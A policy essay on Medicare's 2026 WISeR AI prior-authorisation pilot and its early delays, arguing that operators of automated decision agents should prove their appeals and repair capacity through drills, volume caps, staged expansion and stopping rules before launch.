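On 1 January 2026, Medicare launched WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a programme in six states that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. About a month earlier, one of the companies involved had warned that its software was unfinished. Doctors must get permission in advance for 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, and one private company in each state reviews the requests. A clinician must review every refusal, so WISeR is not a fully autonomous agent, but its staff and software still have to keep up with the requests.

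Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, that requirements kept changing and that the company had no time to test the whole process with doctors. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which it called "the only path available" because CMS would not delay. CMS launched on schedule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the records by suing CMS.

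The companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. EFF found that they missed this target for a significant number, and one went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months.

| State | Company | Problem in CMS's letter |
|---|---|---|
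| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusal |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after a one-month extension |

CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour target, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the programme, reports in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals were taking 15 to 20 days, up from one to three. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle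 farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection.

Hanson points out that the letters do not prove anyone lost necessary care. Performance also varied between states. Humata, the company in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that it approved 88% of requests immediately.

CMS defends WISeR in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, arguing that unnecessary procedures can themselves harm patients and that the programme covers only services that can safely wait. It promised to test the portals for readiness, monitor response times and penalise companies that fell short. Until a portal opened, doctors could send requests through Medicare's regional contractors, or treat the patient without asking and have the claim reviewed before payment. In PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, a CMS spokesperson said that clinicians oversee all AI decisions and that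 poor performance leads to corrective action. In *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, Virtix told Howie (2026) that any pilot presents challenges.

Most of these safeguards could work only after patients had started waiting. The regional contractors forwarded requests to the same companies, so that route added no reviewers. Before the launch, the American Hospital Association (AHA) objected that a doctor could resubmit a refused request or discuss it with the company but could not appeal. The right to a full appeal began only once Medicare had refused to pay for care the patient had already received.

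### The test that would have caught these problems

Before opening the programme in a state, CMS could have required the company there to pass a drill at the expected volume. For two weeks, testers would send realistic requests through the portal. The company would pass only if, for example, 95% of the answers reached the doctor within 72 hours.

Ohio would have failed the test on the first day because it had no working portal. Arizona would have failed once a tester sent one request and waited for the letter. Detecting a backlog like New Jersey's requires a test at full volume, because a company that can send only ten letters a day would still pass a test with a single request.

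The drill might not have delayed the programme for long. Zyter reported that by 28 February, about eight weeks after Medicare began taking requests, it was meeting its deadlines. CMS had announced the companies only eight weeks before the launch. A software engineer at one of them told Think Global Health that even the six months since the programme's announcement was "a stupidly short timeline".

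A drill also needs a good forecast of volume, and CMS had the data to make one because it pays the claims. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) counted about 207,500 people who received these services in the six states in 2024, or roughly 52,000 a quarter. But EFF found that two companies alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Requests probably far outnumbered patients, because some people need several treatments and doctors can resubmit refused requests without limit. A forecast that counted only patients would have made the drill too easy.

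### Turning review capacity into a cap on volume

Reid and colleagues argue that safe operation increasingly depends on whether an organisation's governance can keep pace with the scale of its agents. For appeals, an operator can express this as a limit on the number of decisions:

weekly cap = reviewers × contests each can decide × utilisation ceiling ÷ contests per decision

The invented benefits agency plans 20,000 decisions a week and expects 405 contests from them, or 0.02025 per decision. It has 38 reviewers, who can each decide 12 contests a week. To keep reviewer utilisation at or below 85%, the agency can make at most 38 × 12 × 0.85 ÷ 0.02025, or about 19,100, decisions a week. If contests double, that cap falls to about 9,600. The planned volume exceeds both caps.

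| Forecast | Contests per decision | Weekly cap with 38 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 20,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.011 | 33,900 | 23 |
| Central | 0.020 | 19,100 | 40 |
| Central, doubled | 0.041 | 9,600 | 80 |
| High | 0.042 | 9,200 | 83 |
| Stress | 0.072 | 5,400 | 142 |

The 85% ceiling is a judgement rather than a result from queueing theory. It leaves room for some returned cases and staff turnover, but not for high levels of both. If 10% of decisions came back and turnover took 10% of the reviewers' time, utilisation would reach 105%, so an agency that expects these rates needs a lower ceiling.

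The agency should not launch above the cap for doubled contests, because it has not yet seen how many people will contest the agent's decisions. Using the stress case would be too cautious, because the agency would have to keep 142 reviewers on the payroll in case a shared fault appeared. It should instead stop the agent when such a fault appears.

The payments office may be a tighter limit than the number of reviewers. At full volume, about 120 contests a week would succeed, and each would require a back payment and a corrected record. If the office can handle only 100 of these a week, the cap is about 16,700 decisions, however many reviewers the agency has.

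An operator could also raise its cap by making appeals harder. If a confusing form halved the number of contests, the same 38 reviewers would seem able to support 38,000 decisions a week. To prevent this, the contest rate in the formula should not fall below the original forecast unless rechecks of uncontested refusals show that fewer of them are wrong. Independent testers should also pose as claimants and try to file appeals, including by phone and on paper.

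### Why a cap on appeals does not shorten the wait

An agency short of reviewers might prefer to limit the appeals it handles and leave the agent unchanged. *Flow-by-Flow*, from August 2026, proposes such a cap for institutions such as patent offices and courts. The institution would limit the total time its reviewers spend on cases each week and carry unfinished work over to the next. To choose the limit, it would compare past workloads with error rates and stay below the point where errors start to rise. The paper cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

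The effect on the backlog follows from simple arithmetic:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + new work − cap

If contests double at the benefits agency, capping each reviewer at 30 hours a week still leaves time to read each file properly, but the backlog grows by 354 contests a week. The cap protects reviewers and the quality of their decisions, while claimants wait longer and longer.

Hiring helps only for a while if the work keeps growing by a constant percentage. At an assumed growth rate of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. An institution that starts with exactly enough reviewers and hires nobody could handle only 27% of its new work after five years.

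The paper therefore also proposes limiting what enters the queue by making people wait before they can submit unusually long or numerous documents. This might deter a company that files thousands of patent applications, but it would be unfair to a claimant whose evidence is long because her case is complicated.

The operator of an agent has more control over its caseload than a patent office, which can't limit how many inventions people send it. If the benefits agency lets its agent make fewer decisions, fewer people will have a reason to appeal, which limits both the reviewers' workload and the wait.

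### What the operator has to demonstrate

The cap depends on how fast reviewers work, so the operator has to measure their speed before launch as well as submit its forecast range. A mock week should give the team more contests than it can finish, such as 600, and count how many it decides to the required standard. A test with 405 contests would show only whether the team can handle 405. If the team decides 410 of the 600, the agency's capacity is 410 rather than the 456 it calculated, and the cap falls from 19,100 to 17,200 decisions.

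The drill should use past appeals whose correct outcome is known, in the mix the agency expects. Some should involve long letters written with AI, missing documents or a claimant who needs an interpreter. Testers should file them through the channels real claimants will use. Errors planted on purpose can show whether the reviewers still catch mistakes at the pace of the drill.

A short drill can give a misleading average. Suppose a review takes 2.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 hours because a few cases take very long. After 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 2 to 3 hours. At 3 hours, the cap would be only 16,000 decisions. After 800 cases, which would keep the whole team busy for almost two weeks, the interval narrows to between 2.3 and 2.7 hours. Reviewers may still work harder in a drill than in an ordinary month, so the agency should add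 some unannounced test cases after launch.

The agency should also time its reversals, from the reviewer's decision until the money reaches the claimant's account. A reviewer can decide a case in an afternoon, but the payment can still take six weeks. The agency should time an emergency stop as well. The agent sends 6,000 refusals in a 40-hour week, or 150 an hour, so if staff need four hours to find someone who can authorise the stop, it sends another 600.

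A repair rehearsal tests how staff handle a fault shared by many cases. An outsider plants one in a copy of the agency's records, such as a payslip format that the agent misreads in 300 cases. The staff have to notice the fault, find the affected people, recalculate their payments and prepare the corrections. If they find all 300, they would probably miss no more than about 1% of cases with a similar fault. If the outsider tells them what to look for, the rehearsal tests whether they can find the affected people but not whether they can notice the fault.

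Someone who gains nothing from the launch should choose the test cases, check the results and have the power to refuse approval. WISeR had somewhat independent measurements, since the regional contractors sent CMS status reports on the number of requests and how long decisions took. But the measurements of delay came after the launch, and the public saw them only because EFF sued.

### Expanding in stages

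A drill cannot show how many claimants will contest real refusals, so the agency has to find out by starting small. If claimants have 60 days to appeal and the agency studies four weeks of decisions at each stage, it needs about 13 weeks before it can judge that stage.

| Stage | Decisions a week | What the agency must show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | It has passed the drill, the timed reversals and the repair rehearsal |
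| 2 | 9,600 | Stage 1 produced fewer than 0.04 contests per decision |
| 3 | 19,100 | The contest rate is close to 0.02, and rechecks find no more errors than expected |
| 4 | 20,000 | Two more trained reviewers are deciding cases |

Four weeks at 2,000 decisions should produce about 162 contests. Random variation would usually put the number between 137 and 187, so the agency could easily detect a doubled rate, which would produce 324. The test works only if the agency chooses the first cases at random. If it starts with the simplest claims, it will underestimate from the first stage how many contests will follow.

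If the agent is better than the staff it replaces, going slowly means more people are wrongly refused. Suppose 8% of the staff's refusals are wrong, compared with 5% of the agent's. At full volume, the agent would prevent 180 wrong refusals a week. If the agency spends 13 weeks at each of the first two stages, it fails to prevent about 3,300 wrong refusals that an immediate full launch would have prevented.

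In return, a hidden fault harms fewer people. The payslip fault would cause 1,000 extra wrong refusals a week at full volume but 100 at the first stage. For staging to be worth the delay, such a fault would have to go unnoticed for about four weeks if it were certain to exist, or about 16 weeks if the chance of it were 25%. A fault could last that long, since MiDAS and Robodebt each ran for years, but an agency that checks its refusals well should find it sooner.

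The case against delay is therefore strong only when the operator has good evidence, not just an expectation, that its agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. An agency with such evidence could start at a higher volume or shorten the first stage. It could also have the agent draft the remaining decisions for staff in the meantime, to provide some of the benefit early.

### When to slow down or stop

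The operator should agree on its stopping rules before launch, when it has less to lose by following them. These thresholds are illustrative.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Utilisation above 85% for two weeks | Stop expanding |
| Utilisation above 95%, or any contest more than 30 days old | Reduce the agent's volume |
| Average review time falls by a quarter without an obvious reason | Stop expanding and recheck a sample of the reviewers' decisions |
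| Ten successful contests in a week with the same cause | Stop that type of decision and search for other affected people |

The agency has to act early because contests keep arriving from decisions it has already made. If contests double, the agency takes two weeks to respond, and claimants file four weeks after a refusal, the backlog grows for six weeks and reaches about 2,100. Cutting the agent to 9,600 decisions a week then lets reviewers work through only about 67 old contests a week, so clearing the backlog takes about 32 weeks. Pausing the agent completely clears it in about five weeks. Once a backlog exists, the agency has to cut the volume well below the cap.

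The agency can pause the agent only if it has another way to decide claims. It could keep enough experienced staff to handle urgent claims, or continue existing payments until the agent resumes. In WISeR, CMS could have treated any request that a company hadn't answered within 72 hours as approved. Medicare would have paid for some treatment it considers wasteful, but patients would not have had to wait for companies that missed the deadline. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything was similar, although Ohio doctors were still complaining in March of waits lasting weeks.

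### Precedents for proof before launch

The closest academic precedent is Green's 2021 proposal that agencies provide evidence for their planned human oversight before they adopt an algorithm. Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally could not perform the required oversight.

Green focused mainly on whether people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. An agency could meet that requirement with an experiment that gave staff plenty of time for each case, and still be overwhelmed by 405 contests a week.

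Medicaid provides a precedent for planning appeals before a surge. States had to keep most people enrolled during the COVID-19 pandemic. When that requirement ended in spring 2023, they had to recheck the eligibility of more than 90 million people. Anyone who loses Medicaid can ask for a "fair hearing" before an impartial official, and the state normally has 90 days to act. Before the reviews began, CMS told states to prepare for more hearings. It also recommended that they start no more than a ninth of their renewals in any month, effectively capping the volume. A state that expected to miss the 90-day limit could get more time if it kept covering people while they waited.

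The results were mixed. More than 25 million people lost coverage, about 70% of them for procedural reasons such as an unreturned form. In 2023 CMS found that systems in about 30 states were checking whole households together, so children who still qualified could lose coverage because of a parent. States had to pause some terminations and restore coverage to about half a million people. Planning for hearings did not reveal this fault, since a hearing helps only those who ask for one. No state had to prove that it could handle the hearings before it began.

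Still, the Medicaid reviews help answer the complaint that human decisions face no such test. Most benefits offices have never had to prove they can handle appeals, and Social Security's hearing office would have failed such a test in 2016. But CMS asked states to plan because the number of decisions was about to jump, not because they were using AI. The same requirement could apply to any change that sharply increases adverse decisions, including a new law or a hiring drive. If the existing office already has a backlog, it would be reasonable to require that the agent not make it worse. Requiring the agent's operator to clear the whole backlog first could keep people in a worse system.

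Software companies offer a model for stopping rules. Google's engineers popularised the "error budget", which is the number of failures that a service's reliability target allows. If a service aims to answer 99.9% of requests correctly and receives a million in a month, its budget is 1,000 failures. The team may release new features while budget remains. Once failures use it up, the team releases only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. Managers and engineers thus agree in advance when to stop releasing features, instead of arguing about it every bad month.

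The analogy is weaker for decisions about people. Someone whose web page fails to load can try again a second later, while a wrongly refused claimant may miss a rent payment. Software also records many of its own failures automatically, but the benefits agency has to recheck refusals to find the wrong ones. With its sample of 400, it could not reliably tell a 5% error rate from a 7% one.

Error budgets also point to a moral objection to the capacity test. An operator may treat its ability to repair errors as permission to make them. Suppose the invented agent is wrong in 20% of its refusals. At the central contest rates, the agency would receive 720 contests a week and could pass the test by employing 71 reviewers, but another 720 people a week would be wrongly refused and never contest the decision.

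The launch condition therefore needs a limit on the error rate as well as a test of review capacity. The operator measures the error rate by rechecking a random sample of decisions. It should also have to correct any known fault that it can fix at a reasonable cost, even if its reviewers could handle the appeals. Otherwise, claimants would have to appeal to correct errors that the operator could have prevented.

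### Small operators

The invented agency can spread the cost of its drill over a million decisions a year, but a housing charity whose agent makes 100 decisions a week has far fewer to spread it over. The charity could handle the appeals, which would number about two a week and take five hours of work. But a repair rehearsal costs much the same for an organization of any size, and if the charity's only reviewer takes two weeks off, nobody can review appeals during that time.

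The vendor could do some of this work once for all its customers, for example by building the search tool and rehearsing repairs with it. Small operators could share a panel of reviewers, which would also cover holidays. A regulator could ask for less evidence when an agent makes few decisions and staff can easily undo them.

Exempting small operators completely would be risky, because they often buy the same product. A thousand charities using one agent would together make 100,000 decisions a week, five times as many as the benefits agency. A fault in the agent would affect all of their clients.

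### Whether liability or insurance would work better

Some people would rather make operators pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. This avoids a fixed test that may not suit every business, and it doesn't delay an operator whose agent works well. Liability may be enough for large, visible losses, such as a bank transfer to the wrong company, because the victim knows about the loss and can afford a lawyer.

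Liability works badly for small losses that people don't challenge. If the benefits agency wrongly refuses 300 people in a week and owes each $500, it withholds $150,000 that week. The 120 who contest and win receive the $60,000 they were owed, and the agency keeps the other $90,000. Liability would discourage these errors only if the agency had to pay more than it owed, or had to find and pay the people who never complained.

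WISeR already has a financial penalty of this kind. CMS does not pay a company for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, and may take back money it has already paid. But the company loses nothing if the patient gives up, and EFF found that low scores for speed and accuracy reduce a company's payment rate by only 5% to 10%. These penalties did not prevent the programme's early delays. Larger ones might have, although a company can't train reviewers or finish its software in a few weeks just because the penalty is higher.

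Insurance could lead to an earlier check. An insurer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to examine the appeals office before it sells a policy. It could require the same drill and repair rehearsal, and charge more to operators that do badly. This would suit private companies whose risks vary widely. But an insurer covers only losses the operator would otherwise have to pay, so it has little reason to look for claimants who never complain. Insurers also have few past claims to help them estimate the cost of a new agent's errors, and many public agencies pay for their own losses instead of buying insurance. For those agencies, a legislature or an independent regulator would have to impose the launch condition.
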